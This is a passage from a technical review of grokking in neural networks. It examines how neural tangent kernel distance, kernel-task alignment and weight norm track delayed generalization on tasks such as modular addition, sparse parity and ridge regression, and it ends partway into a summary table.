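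The weaker reading has better support. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues examined the NTK's eigenfunctions during training. While the network was overfitting, the eigenfunctions provided spurious features that did not generalize. Later, the leading eigenfunctions aligned well with the predictive input features, and the network generalized. A network under gradient flow learns patterns with large eigenvalues fastest, so this change in the kernel also changed what the network could easily learn. For modular addition, Lin found one group of large eigenvalues already visible at initialization and another that appeared at the grokking transition.

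Some useful features, however, form before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues found that the periodic components of their transformer's outputs improved during the plateau, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that such measures can detect generalizing features before test performance rises. In experiments modelled on those of Power and colleagues, *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that representations began to collapse, with the activations for each label drawing together, before the model generalized.

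These results are consistent with the weaker reading if useful features grow gradually during the plateau and test accuracy rises once they are strong enough to determine most answers. The theory of Pracher and colleagues predicts this pattern.

The weaker reading would be less plausible if a network had good features long before the onset and failed on test examples only because its last layer used them badly. A linear probe can detect this, since it would classify test examples correctly while the network got them wrong. The MNIST example shows a hint of this problem. Before the onset, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the last layer had overfit the training images. But the features were also deteriorating at the time, so the last layer was not the only cause of the delay.

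### Early movement is a poor warning sign

An early rise in kernel distance during the plateau does little to predict whether a network will generalize, partly because the movement may have nothing to do with the task. Pracher and colleagues distinguish between a kernel's departure from the lazy regime and the task content it acquires, and kernel distance measures only the departure. In sparse parity, the kernel's leading features were spurious while the network overfitted. In the MNIST example, the representation changed early but became worse.

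Kernels also move in runs that never generalize. In the polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues, the network trained on 50 examples built up a linear function and never lost it, and its kernel must have changed in the process. The change may have been small, since shifting every weight vector in the same direction by a tenth of its typical length produces a kernel distance of only about 0.01 with 100 inputs and ε = 1. The network trained on 120 examples, which did grok, also began by building a linear function, so early movement from this source would not distinguish the run that grokked from the one that failed.

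Fort and colleagues found that the kernel also moves rapidly early in the ordinary training of deep networks, where test accuracy improves without a long delay. To find out how often early movement occurs without later generalization, researchers would need to compare grokking runs with runs that fit their training data and never generalize. The "non-grokking" runs in *Two Speeds of Learning* are unsuitable for this comparison because they do generalize, just without the long delay.

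Even if early kernel movement reliably preceded generalization, it would probably not predict when generalization would begin. In the permutation task of Power and colleagues, removing 1% of the training data greatly lengthened the delay before generalization, but such a small change would presumably have little effect on how the kernel moves while the network fits its training set.

Kernel distance cannot exceed 1, and it can cover most of that range early in training. Suppose that 1,000 training examples start with orthogonal gradients of equal length, so that K₀ = I. While memorizing, the network adds one irrelevant feature z, which is +1 on some examples and −1 on the others, and the kernel becomes I + 0.1zzᵀ. The new feature accounts for only 9% of each gradient's squared length, but the kernel distance is already 0.67. As in the earlier four-point example, replacing z with the correct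 labels would leave the distance unchanged. Real initial kernels are not so simple, and a large component shared by all examples would make the distance rise more slowly. But if memorization has already moved the kernel far from its initial state, the later change that matters for generalization may barely affect the distance.

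## When does the kernel become aligned with the task?

The kernel aligns with the task gradually, and in several experiments it does so fastest around grokking onset. Kernel distance can't show this alignment, so researchers compare K with a target defined by the task. The target is the set of relevant input entries for sparse parity and a family of waves for modular addition, and it can be the labels for any classification task. These comparisons don't always agree, because a kernel can match the training labels without matching the rule behind them.

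### Sparse parity

In a very wide network with random initial weights, the kernel's value for two strings depends only on how many of their entries agree. Over random strings of length 40, the eigenfunctions of such a kernel are products of entries: 40 single entries, 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and so on. Products of the same length have the same eigenvalue, and all the eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), so the correct triple accounts for at most 1/9,880 of that average.

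In the experiment of Sanguino Baustiste and colleagues, the leading eigenfunctions turned from spurious features to the predictive entries at the onset of generalization.

Spurious features are easy to find in a small training set. Over all strings, the product for a wrong triple agrees with the label exactly half the time, but on 1,000 training strings, the best-matching of the 9,879 wrong triples will agree with it about 56% of the time by chance. A kernel that strengthened such products would become better aligned with the training labels, but not with the labels of new strings. For parity, checking which inputs the eigenfunctions depend on is therefore more informative than measuring alignment on the training set.

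The kernel becomes much simpler if the hidden units come to respond only to the three relevant entries. Their activations can then take at most eight patterns, one for each setting of those entries, so every eigenfunction of the last-layer kernel with a nonzero eigenvalue belongs to an eight-dimensional space of functions that includes the label.

### Why waves suit modular addition

In modular addition, output c should be 1 when a + b has remainder c and 0 otherwise. One can write this target as a sum of waves:

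y_c(a, b) = 1/p + (2/p) Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), for k from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

If c is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1 and the total is 1. If it isn't, the cosines add up to −½, which cancels the constant 1/p. The cosines are called Fourier modes, and k is their frequency. Pracher and colleagues use an equivalent formula with complex numbers to choose the directions in which they expect the kernel to grow.

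No function of a plus a function of b can produce a wave in a + b. The network has to multiply waves of the same frequency. With ω = 2πk/p,

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.

A kernel that suits the task should therefore have large eigenvalues for waves in a + b, not only for waves in a or in b.

Wave-shaped eigenvectors can also come from the symmetry of the addition table rather than from anything the network has learned. If the kernel entry for two answers depends only on their difference modulo p, then waves are eigenvectors of the kernel, whatever the values of its entries. The sizes of the eigenvalues are better evidence of learning, because they determine which waves the network can learn quickly.

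### Waves across the addition table

Lin's feed-forward network for addition modulo 29 has one hidden layer, which squares its activations. Its kernel covers all 841 pairs of a and b, and after training, two groups of 56 large eigenvalues each stand out. To identify a group, Lin added up the squared inner products between its eigenvectors and a family of 28 waves, a sine and a cosine for each of 14 frequencies. This sum, the group's score, is 28 if the eigenvectors span the whole family. The first group scored 27.5 for waves in a, and the second scored 26.5 for waves in a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

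The first group (waves in a and waves in b) is already present before training. Lin traced this to a factor x · x′ in the first-layer kernel, which is zero unless two pairs have the same a or the same b. For a very wide version of this network with independent random weights, the initial first-layer kernel for a single output is, up to a constant factor, 4 for a pair with itself, 1 for two pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. Its eigenvalues are as follows.

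| Functions of the pair (a, b) | Number | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Functions of a alone or b alone, with mean zero | 56 | 31 |
| All other patterns | 784 | 2 |

The 28 waves in a + b are among the 784 patterns that share the initial kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The kernel therefore favors functions that can't solve the task and gives the useful waves no advantage over the other 756 patterns. Training has to strengthen the useful waves selectively.

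The second group of large eigenvalues, which appears at the grokking transition, contains these useful waves. It also contains waves in a − b, which don't help with addition. They are probably a by-product of multiplication, since

cos ωa cos ωb = ½[cos ω(a + b) + cos ω(a − b)].

The same products can help with a related task. *Two Speeds of Learning* froze the hidden layers of networks trained on addition and fitted a new linear classifier to predict a − b. Late in training, the classifier did better on unseen pairs when the frozen layers came from a network that had grokked than when they came from a control run without grokking. The experiment didn't test whether shared waves were the reason.

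Lin found that the alignment between the kernel's eigenvectors and the relevant waves kept changing during training and changed fastest near grokking onset. If the rate of change rose and fell fairly symmetrically, about half the change would have come before the peak. This is consistent with useful features growing during the plateau, but not with all of them appearing at once.

In a one-layer transformer, the kernel's leading eigenvectors also matched waves, but far fewer of them. Lin trained the transformer on half of the pairs modulo 29, using AdamW and the cross-entropy loss. In one run the network relied on only two frequencies, 1 and 12, while other random seeds led to other frequencies. The kernels of different layers differed in size by orders of magnitude, so Lin analyzed each layer separately. The leading eigenvectors for the attention layer and for both matrices of the feed-forward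 layer matched waves in a and b, while those for the output layer matched waves in a + b. The scores were between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4.

Since the frequencies vary between seeds, researchers need to identify which ones a network eventually uses before they can trace the corresponding waves back through training. They can't rely on a large gap between eigenvalues instead, because sharp gaps didn't appear in every seed.

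The eigenvectors of a kernel from late in training are most informative if that kernel reproduces what the network has learned. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* starts from the empirical NTK hypothesis, the conjecture that kernel regression with the kernel from the end of training can approximate the trained network, even if training was far from lazy. Researchers have confirmed this in some cases but don't know in general when it is true.

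Outside arithmetic, it is harder to say what the kernel should align with, because no formula lists the features that a good language model must have. Lin also studied Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using passages from a collection of simple stories, and compared the kernel's leading eigenvectors with an automatically generated set of grammatical features, such as parts of speech. The eigenvectors matched these features better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did. The model had already finished training, so the experiment does not show when this alignment arose or whether it accompanied grokking.

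### The label kernel modulo 97

Pracher and colleagues looked for waves across the 97 possible answers rather than across the whole addition table. They used the label kernel, normalized so that every diagonal entry is 1, so the matrix doesn't depend on the kernel's overall scale.

If the kernel contained only one frequency k, the entry for answers c and c′ would be cos(2πk(c − c′)/97), and a plot of the matrix would show diagonal stripes. For k = 1, neighboring answers would have an entry of nearly 1, and answers 48 apart would have an entry of nearly −1. In the actual run, periodic structure strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy was already saturated for much of this time. Pracher and colleagues also matched four leading eigenvectors backwards from the final checkpoint and found that they became more wavelike.

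Stripes are visible only if some frequencies are stronger than others. If all 48 were equally strong, their sum would be 1 on the diagonal and about −0.01 everywhere else, so the matrix would have no visible stripes. Every pattern with a mean of zero would also have the same eigenvalue, so small random differences would determine the computed eigenvectors. The label kernel therefore shows which frequencies have become stronger than the others. But the target contains all 48 frequencies in equal amounts, so a network that strengthened them all equally could generalize without producing stripes.

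It is also unclear how much of this change came before the onset. Pracher and colleagues don't state an onset for this run, but their other experiments allow a rough estimate. They trained 40 networks of the same size on the same task with a smaller learning rate and weaker weight decay, and these reached 50% test accuracy after 20,200 updates on average. The product of learning rate and weight decay was 9.5 times as large in the label-kernel run. If the delay shrinks in proportion, as their theory predicts, that run would have reached 50% at about update 2,100, or somewhat later because its strong weight decay also slows the kernel's growth. Much of the change after update 3,000 may therefore have come after test accuracy began to rise.

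The run shows that the kernel kept reorganizing after the network fitted the training data, as the theory of residual-driven growth predicts. It can't show whether periodic structure was strong enough to predict new sums before accuracy rose. Testing that would require closely spaced checkpoints around the onset and measurements of each wave's strength before scaling the diagonal.

### Alignment on training and test examples

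*Two Speeds of Learning* has much denser measurements, with about 200 checkpoints per run. These are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so in a run of 10,000 epochs each comes about 5% later than the one before. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the centered alignment between the last-layer NTK and the labels, separately for training and test examples. They also tracked training alignment minus test alignment.

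In a feed-forward network trained on permutation composition, this gap was large and positive before the onset. It peaked at about the time training accuracy saturated, then shrank towards zero as the network completed grokking. Saturation means training accuracy reached 99% and stayed there for at least three checkpoints, and completion means test accuracy reached 95% of its eventual maximum. Across the six combinations of task and network, the average gap was typically largest on the plateau between saturation and the onset.

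The gap shows that the hidden features group training examples by answer more strongly than they group test examples, so memorization affects the hidden layers too. The paper instead interprets the gap as evidence that the last layer learns in a direction that favors the training examples. But the last-layer kernel does not include the last layer's own weights, so replacing them with random numbers would leave the gap unchanged.

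The gap was much smaller in control runs without grokking. However, the researchers usually produced these controls by changing several settings at once, including β, which multiplies the last layer's initial weights.

| Task and network | Training examples (grokking) | Training examples (control) | Other changes in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, feed-forward | 3,164 | 3,797 | Smaller β, higher learning rate, fewer epochs |
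| Addition, transformer | 3,797 | 3,797 | Smaller β, higher learning rate |
| Permutations, feed-forward | 6,000 | 10,800 | Smaller β, fewer epochs |
| Permutations, transformer | 5,760 | 10,800 | Smaller β, higher learning rate, weaker decay, more epochs |
| Parity, feed-forward | 1,200 | 5,000 | Smaller β, higher learning rate |
| Parity, transformer | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lower learning rate, weaker decay, fewer epochs |

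More training data should reduce the gap whether or not a network groks. The sizes of the training and test sets can also affect the gap directly. For the identity kernel, the centered alignment with C equally common labels and n examples is √((C − 1)/(n − 1)). In the permutation run with grokking, this gives 0.14 for the 6,000 training examples and 0.12 for the 8,400 test examples, a gap of +0.02. In the control, it gives 0.10 for 10,800 training examples and 0.18 for 3,600 test examples, a gap of −0.08. If alignment was computed on the full sets, a kernel with no useful features would therefore have a smaller gap in the control.

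The addition transformer provides the fairest comparison because its grokking and control runs used equally large training sets, so set size can't explain the difference between them. The control differed in β and in its learning rate, which the researchers divided by β. A smaller β should make training less lazy, as a smaller α does, so the lazy-to-rich hypothesis would predict the smaller gap. One of the paper's appendices describes β as having the opposite effect, but another, which follows Kumar and colleagues, describes a large β as making training lazier.

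### Why alignment can fall

Kumar and colleagues found that alignment rose steadily in their polynomial model. *Two Speeds of Learning* reports that it rose steadily in some runs on standard tasks but not in others. A fall in alignment doesn't necessarily mean the network is losing useful features.

Suppose a network has learned modular addition perfectly and its last hidden layer contains only waves in a + b, at m of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies. The centered label kernel spreads its weight equally over p − 1 directions, while this last-layer kernel uses only 2m of them. Their alignment can be at most

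√(2m/(p − 1)).

The limit is 0.38 with two frequencies and p = 29, and 0.30 with five frequencies and p = 113. A memorizing network could in principle reach an alignment of 1 on its training examples by giving all examples with the same answer the same activations and keeping different answers equally far apart. If it later switched to a few waves, its alignment on the training set would fall even as it learned the rule. Whether this happened in any of these runs is unknown, but the possibility is one reason to measure alignment with individual waves as well as with the labels.

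For the same reason, a shrinking gap between training and test alignment could mean that test alignment rose, training alignment fell, or both. One analysis of the addition transformer helps a little. The researchers smoothed the two alignment curves and correlated their changes between consecutive checkpoints. The correlation was close to 1 for every value of β they tried, while the corresponding correlations for loss and accuracy became negative when β was above 1. This suggests that test alignment was already changing along with training alignment while test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy.

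However, the correlation doesn't show whether the changes are similar in size, since two curves can rise and fall together even if one moves ten times as far. When the researchers analyzed the stages of training separately, across all the tasks, the correlations were lower around the onset and completion of grokking, when one would expect test alignment to catch up.

Alignment can also rise for wrong labels. *Two Speeds of Learning* describes an image classifier trained on data with some deliberately incorrect labels. Late in training, the kernel became better aligned with the labels of mislabelled examples than with those of correctly labelled training or test images. Training rewards agreement with whatever labels are given, so only alignment on test examples is evidence of whether the features generalize.

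Critical dimension correctly ranked the two-layer networks from lazy to rich. NTK alignment distinguished some of the settings early on, but the curves later crossed and no longer gave the correct ranking. Higher alignment at a given step therefore doesn't prove that one network has learned richer features than another.

### Centroid alignment on XOR data

A measure that takes less compute uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input instead of the parameters. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) defines the centroid μ of an input x as the sum of these gradients over all outputs. Centroid alignment is the cosine similarity between x and μ. Unlike kernel alignment, it doesn't compare a kernel with the labels.

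They tested it on a version of XOR, a classification problem in which the label is the product of the input's first two entries. Each input has 40,000 entries. The first two are +1 or −1, and the rest are random noise of +0.05 or −0.05. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on 400 examples for 1,000 updates of full-batch gradient descent, with the learning rate and weight decay both set to 0.1.

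Walker and colleagues tracked centroid alignment for one training example. It rose little while the network memorized, then increased as the network generalized. After a slight plateau it rose again, as the network became less sensitive to extra noise in the irrelevant entries.

Walker and colleagues connect this measure to the NTK with a theorem for two-layer networks with a single output. By this theorem, x · μ changes at a rate given by the kernel entries between x and the training examples, each multiplied by that example's error. But in a ReLU network without biases, x · μ is the output f(x), so this is the usual NTK equation for the output. They conclude that a change in x · μ implies a change in the kernel. That doesn't follow, because in lazy training the output changes while the kernel stays fixed.

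They also computed the kernel directly in a network that learned to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In that network, x · μ changed during the same period as the average kernel entry between one training image and the others. This supports a link in that run, but the average entry could also change if the whole kernel grew without changing shape.

On the XOR data, weight decay could also explain the rise. With these settings, it would halve any component of the weights about every 69 updates unless the training data sustained that component. The random initial weights contribute to μ but point in directions mostly unrelated to x. As they fade, the cosine similarity between x and μ can increase even if the remaining features stay the same.

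High centroid alignment also differs from relying on the correct entries. The two relevant entries make up only about 2% of the squared length of each input. A network that used these entries alone would be completely insensitive to noise in the others, but its centroid alignment could be at most √(2/102), or 0.14. An alignment above 0.14 would mean that the output still depended on some of the irrelevant entries.

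Walker and colleagues also measured centroid alignment in the modular addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. It again changed along with test accuracy, but less clearly than in their other experiments. They suggest that centroid alignment is better suited to networks that classify inputs by similarity than to networks that learn an algorithm. The relevant waves are known for modular addition, so measuring the kernel along those waves shows more directly when it becomes aligned with the task.

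### Changes before and during grokking

The last-layer features begin to separate the labels before grokking onset. The clearest evidence is the early fall in critical dimension on test examples, and the correlated changes in training and test alignment are consistent with this. The gap between the two alignments opens even earlier, while the network is still fitting its training data, so it indicates memorization rather than approaching generalization.

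Several other changes happen near the onset. In sparse parity, the leading eigenfunctions shift to the predictive entries. In modular addition, the eigenvectors turn fastest towards the relevant waves, and on the XOR data, centroid alignment rises. The gap between training and test alignment closes somewhat later, before test accuracy stops rising.

The order of events within that cluster is uncertain. Smoothing the accuracy curve over five checkpoints, as *Two Speeds of Learning* does, could shift the measured onset by up to about 10%. The paper also uses a low onset threshold. A threshold of 90% would place the onset much later in the same run, so a change halfway up the accuracy curve would come before the onset instead of after it.

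For the label kernel, test accuracy is roughly estimated to rise near update 2,100. The checkpoints on either side, at updates 1,000 and 3,000, are too far apart to settle the question. Measuring the strength of each wave on the block of the kernel between training and test examples, at every saved checkpoint, would show whether the useful waves become strong before test accuracy starts to rise.

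## How do kernel measures differ from weight norm?

Weight norm is the length of the vector of all parameters. Kernel distance and alignment depend on how the network's gradients compare across examples. The norm can change without either kernel measure changing, and vice versa.

### Rescaling and rotation

Take a homogeneous network of degree D and multiply every weight by a positive number c. The outputs grow by a factor of c^D. A gradient is a change in output per unit change in a weight, so the gradients grow by c^(D−1). The entries of K grow by the square of that factor:

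K(cθ) = c^(2D−2) K(θ).

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the common factor, so the kernel distance between the old and new kernels is zero and alignment stays the same. The predicted classes also stay the same, because every score grows by the same factor. In such a network, a change in norm alone therefore can't raise test accuracy; the weights also have to change direction.

The small network f(x) = u(w · x) has D = 2. The table shows its kernel on two inputs, (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1, for five choices of weights. Distances are measured from the kernel in the first row.

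| Weights | Norm | Entries of K (first row; second row) | Kernel distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, w = (1, 0) | 1.41 | 2, 0; 0, 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| u = 2, w = (2, 0) | 2.83 | 8, 0; 0, 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| u = 1, w = (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 1.5, −0.5; −0.5, 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| u = 1, w = (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| u = 2, w = (0.5, 0) | 2.06 | 4.25, 0; 0, 4 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

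Doubling all the weights doubles the norm but doesn't change either kernel measure. Rotating w by 45° changes the kernel without changing the norm, and only alignment distinguishes a rotation towards the labels from a rotation away from them.

The last row shows that both kinds of measure can change even when the function the network computes does not. Doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged for every input but changes the norm, the kernel distance and the alignment.

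These exact results require the network to be homogeneous. Pracher and colleagues note that ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, while biases, normalization layers and standard attention generally break homogeneity. Rescaling a transformer's weights may therefore change the kernel's shape as well as its size.

### The weight-norm account

An older explanation attributes grokking to the weight norm. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark compared loss at different weight norms. Training loss was low at every norm above a certain level, but test loss was low only in an intermediate range. So a network that starts with large weights can fit its training data at a norm where it still fails on test examples. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until their norm reaches the range where the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on handwritten digits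 by enlarging the initial weights.

Varma, Shah and colleagues gave a related account in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). They proposed that a network contains one circuit (a group of weights that work together) that memorizes and another that generalizes. The memorizing circuit forms faster, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it can reach the same loss with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay therefore gradually favors the generalizing circuit.

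Both accounts predict that the weight norm is high when the network has memorized its training set and falls as test accuracy rises. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards small weights, the norm should not fall and the network should not grok. Neither account directly predicts anything about the shape of the kernel.

### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues found that grokking can occur while the weight norm increases. In their example, a network learning addition modulo 23, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and trained on 90% of the 529 pairs. They used the squared loss and plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 100 and no weight decay. They found the same learning curves for several other primes from 13 to 31.

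This rules out a falling norm, and weight decay, as a general requirement for grokking. It is weaker evidence against the claim that generalizing circuits are more efficient, because that claim compares solutions with equal loss. In the similar run described earlier, training loss kept falling after training accuracy became perfect, and larger weights may have been needed to fit the targets more closely. A memorizing solution with the same final loss might have needed an even larger norm. Comparing the two solutions would test the efficiency claim more directly.

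Kumar and colleagues did not measure the kernel in the run modulo 23. Their polynomial task is more informative because both the weight norm and the alignment rose as the network generalized. The lazy-to-rich account predicts the rise in alignment, whereas the norm account would predict a fall in norm.

### Grokking while the kernel is fixed

The reverse case comes from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weight norm. Under plain gradient descent, this penalty is the same as weight decay. The model is f(x) = θ · φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features. Its gradient with respect to θ is φ(x), so

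K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′),

whatever the value of θ. Kernel distance stays at exactly zero and alignment never changes.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that this model can still grok. Suppose that there are more features than training examples. One can then split θ into a part that lies in the span of the training examples' features and a part θ⊥ that is orthogonal to all of them. Changing θ⊥ has no effect on any training output, so the training loss provides no gradient in that direction and only weight decay acts on it. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, after t steps

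θ⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t θ⊥(0).

The rest of θ fits the training data quickly. But the features of a test example usually overlap with θ⊥, so the random initial weights keep distorting test outputs until weight decay removes them.

For random features, Xu and colleagues give a lower bound on the step at which the test loss first falls to a threshold ε:

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν²/(8mε)] / (2.02ηλ).

Here n is the number of examples, m the number of features and ν² the variance of the initial weights. In their standard setting, n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.01, so the test loss stays above the threshold for at least 12,000 steps. Their upper bound on the time the training loss takes to fall is about 1,500 steps, using a typical value for the one quantity that depends on the particular sample. Halving λ would double the 12,000-step bound but barely change the 1,500-step bound.

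This setting is much easier than modular addition, however. The true weight vector has length 1 and each feature has a variance of 1/1,000, so a model that always outputs zero has a test loss of only 0.001, already below the threshold of 0.01. To count as generalizing, the model only has to lose the effect of its random initial weights. With enough examples, the theorem also covers targets that the model must learn from the data. But always outputting zero does not solve modular addition, and the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues implies that a fixed kernel would need to train on far more of the addition table than networks that grok usually do.

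The weight norm falls in ridge regression, but even here it is an imprecise guide to generalization. Kim analyzed a linear model with 60 parameters and 8 training examples. Of its 60 independent weight directions, 8 affect the training outputs, 12 affect outputs only on new inputs, and 40 affect no output at all. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the 12 and the 40 at the same rate, so much of the fall in norm doesn't affect generalization. When Kim rescaled only the component along the 12 directions, the training outputs stayed the same but the delay before generalization changed. Making that component ten times larger adds about 1,100 steps to the delay.

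### The same timing with and without feature learning

The delay in ridge regression is proportional to 1/(ηλ), as is the delay Pracher and colleagues predict for a network whose kernel grows. Kim extended the result for linear models to gradient descent with momentum, in which each step retains a fraction β of the previous one. If weight decay passes through the momentum term, the irrelevant weights fade in a time proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). If the optimizer applies decay directly to the weights, the time is proportional to 1/(ηλ), which is 20 times as long for β = 0.95. Two runs with the same stated settings could therefore have very different delays if their optimizers implement weight decay differently.

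Kim then tested the formula on a nonlinear network for addition modulo 17, with 128 hidden units, 158 training pairs and initial weights five times their usual size. In one run, training accuracy reached 100% at about step 400 and test accuracy reached 90% at about step 10,500. The time to reach 90% test accuracy was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) across the runs that reached it in a grid of 27 settings, with a fitted exponent of 1.01.

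The network nevertheless departed from the linear model. Kim identified the weight directions that affected test outputs but not training outputs at step 2,000, and tracked the component of the weights along them. That component shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim attributes this to the gradients turning substantially during grokking, as they would if the network was learning features. This is indirect evidence that the kernel changed, because rotating all the gradients together would leave K unchanged. But it suggests that a formula from a fixed-kernel model can predict the scaling of the delay even in a network that learns features.

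Late in the main run, the excess test loss shrank by 0.045% per step, compared with 0.060% from the formula. This agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Kim's theory allows the loss to shrink at either the basic rate or twice that rate, depending on the task, and the measured value is far from the doubled rate. All of these runs used the same initialization and training set.

### Why the norm and the kernel often change together

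In most grokking experiments, the settings that control the norm also affect the kernel. Large initial weights make training lazier. By the scaling rule, if the initial weights are c times as large, the gradients are c^(D−1) times as large, so the weights need to move less to fit the same targets. Relative to the length of the weight vector, the movement shrinks by a factor of c^D. For D = 2, doubling the initial weights cuts the relative movement to a quarter, which keeps the gradients, and so the kernel, closer to their initial values.

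Kumar and colleagues confirmed this on a two-layer network by varying the scale σ of the initial weights and the output multiplier α. The relative change in the weights and the final test loss depended on σ²α, as the argument predicts for D = 2. On handwritten digits, large initial weights produced grokking, and reducing α removed it without changing the initial norm. Large initial weights can therefore delay generalization because they make training lazy, not because the generalizing solution must have a smaller norm.

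Weight decay can change the shape of the kernel because fitting the training data counteracts the decay more in some directions than in others. In a homogeneous network, shrinking all the weights equally would leave the shape unchanged. Suppose that u = 1 and w = (1, 1) in the small network above, and that only the first input entry matters for the task. Decay might shrink w to (1, 0.5) if the training data sustain only its first entry. The norm then falls from 1.73 to 1.5, and the kernel moves by a distance of 0.04. The residual that weight decay leaves on the training examples can also change some weights more than others.

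Laziness and weight decay can offset each other. Kumar and colleagues first trained the transformer from Nanda and colleagues with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1, which gave a long delay. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 as well brought it back. They interpret this as evidence that weight decay shortens the delay by moving the kernel, but they did not measure the kernel in these runs. The effects of α in transformers can also be confounded with those of other settings.

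### Predicting the delay from the norm

Two related papers use the norm to predict how long grokking takes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, write V for the squared weight norm and propose

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post).

V_mem is the value of V when training accuracy reaches 99%, and V_post is its value after grokking. The delay runs from 99% training accuracy to 99% test accuracy. The formula gives the time V takes to fall from V_mem to V_post if it shrinks exponentially at rate γ.

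The main tests of the formula used one-layer transformers trained with AdamW. For ten random seeds on addition modulo 97, V fell from an average of about 3,700 to about 300. The formula gave a mean delay of 1,251 steps, compared with a measured mean of 1,000. Across 49 runs with seven primes, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. These calculations use the norm after grokking, so they explain the delay only in retrospect. A version that makes its prediction at the time of memorization had a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds.

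The law works less well over a wide range of settings. If the norm ratio stayed the same, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 20 should make grokking take about 20 times as long. Instead, the mean time rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of nearly 120. No network grokked within 15,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 or less, and none ever grokked with a weight decay of 5. Plain stochastic gradient descent with the standard settings never fitted the training data, because weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero.

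Truong and colleagues also prove that a delay requires V_mem to be larger than V_post. The proof assumes weight decay, so it doesn't apply to the rising-norm run of Kumar and colleagues. The runs with a weight decay of 2 are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Three of ten seeds grokked, after an average of about 44,000 steps, although V_mem and V_post were both about 600. These networks would contradict this requirement if they memorized early, but not if they reached 99% training accuracy only shortly before grokking, because then there was almost no delay.

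The second paper, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replaces V_post with a threshold V* that the researchers estimate in advance:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ).

The constant κ corrects for AdamW. The values κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501 were estimated from runs with one combination of settings and kept for all later predictions. With ηλ = 0.001 and a typical V_mem of about 11,900, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

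| Test runs | Number of runs | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| New learning rates and weight decays | 26 | 17.7% |
| Also a feed-forward network | 34 | 18.0% |
| Also other primes | 46 | 23.3% |

Delays in the first group varied by a factor of 41, and repeated runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so an error of 17.7% is about as low as one could expect. But the error was 67% for p = 53. The formula has been tested only on small algorithmic tasks with AdamW, and κ ranges from about 0.18 to 0.37 between architectures. κ also depends on how one fits the norm curve. The norm-separation paper lets V level off above zero and finds a shrinking rate of 1.41ηλ, while this paper fits a pure exponential and finds about 0.48ηλ.

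### Norm and direction together

The formula contains only the norm, but Truong and colleagues argue that the direction of the weights has to change too. They measured the angle between the current weight vector and the weight vector at memorization. In the main set of runs, grokking occurred when this angle was about 47°. Using a constant estimated from runs with p = 89, they predicted the angle for p = 97 to within about one degree.

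At the moment of memorization, they then held the norm constant in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of these six networks grokked, whereas all three unmodified networks did. However, the weights in the six runs also turned by only about 12°. The interventions therefore blocked both kinds of change, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Networks can grok with a constant norm, as they did in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, the study of arithmetic modulo 59 described earlier, which held the norm at a chosen level throughout training.

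Another intervention separates the two better. In three runs, the researchers multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorization, which reduces V by 19% without changing their direction. According to the formula, with ηλ = 0.001, this should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. Instead, the median delay became 80 steps longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer. Three runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that V predicts the delay partly because it usually falls while something else is changing.

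The angle between weight vectors can't replace kernel distance either. In ridge regression, the weight vector changes direction as its irrelevant part shrinks, but the kernel stays fixed. Swapping two hidden units can also rotate the weight vector by a large angle without changing the kernel or any output.

The theorem behind the 47° threshold assumes that the outputs are nearly linear in the weights between memorization and grokking, and therefore that the kernel barely changes during the delay. Truong and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the useful features have already formed by the time the network has memorized its training set. This conflicts with the results on modular addition and parity, where the kernel or the hidden features continue to change after memorization. Because Truong and colleagues estimated the formula's constants from data, it could predict delays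 accurately even if the assumption were false, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether the kernel changes.

### What each measure shows

The table compares the measures in the main cases. "Unknown" means that the experiment did not include the measurement.

| Case | Weight norm | Kernel distance from the start | Kernel-target alignment | Delay and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
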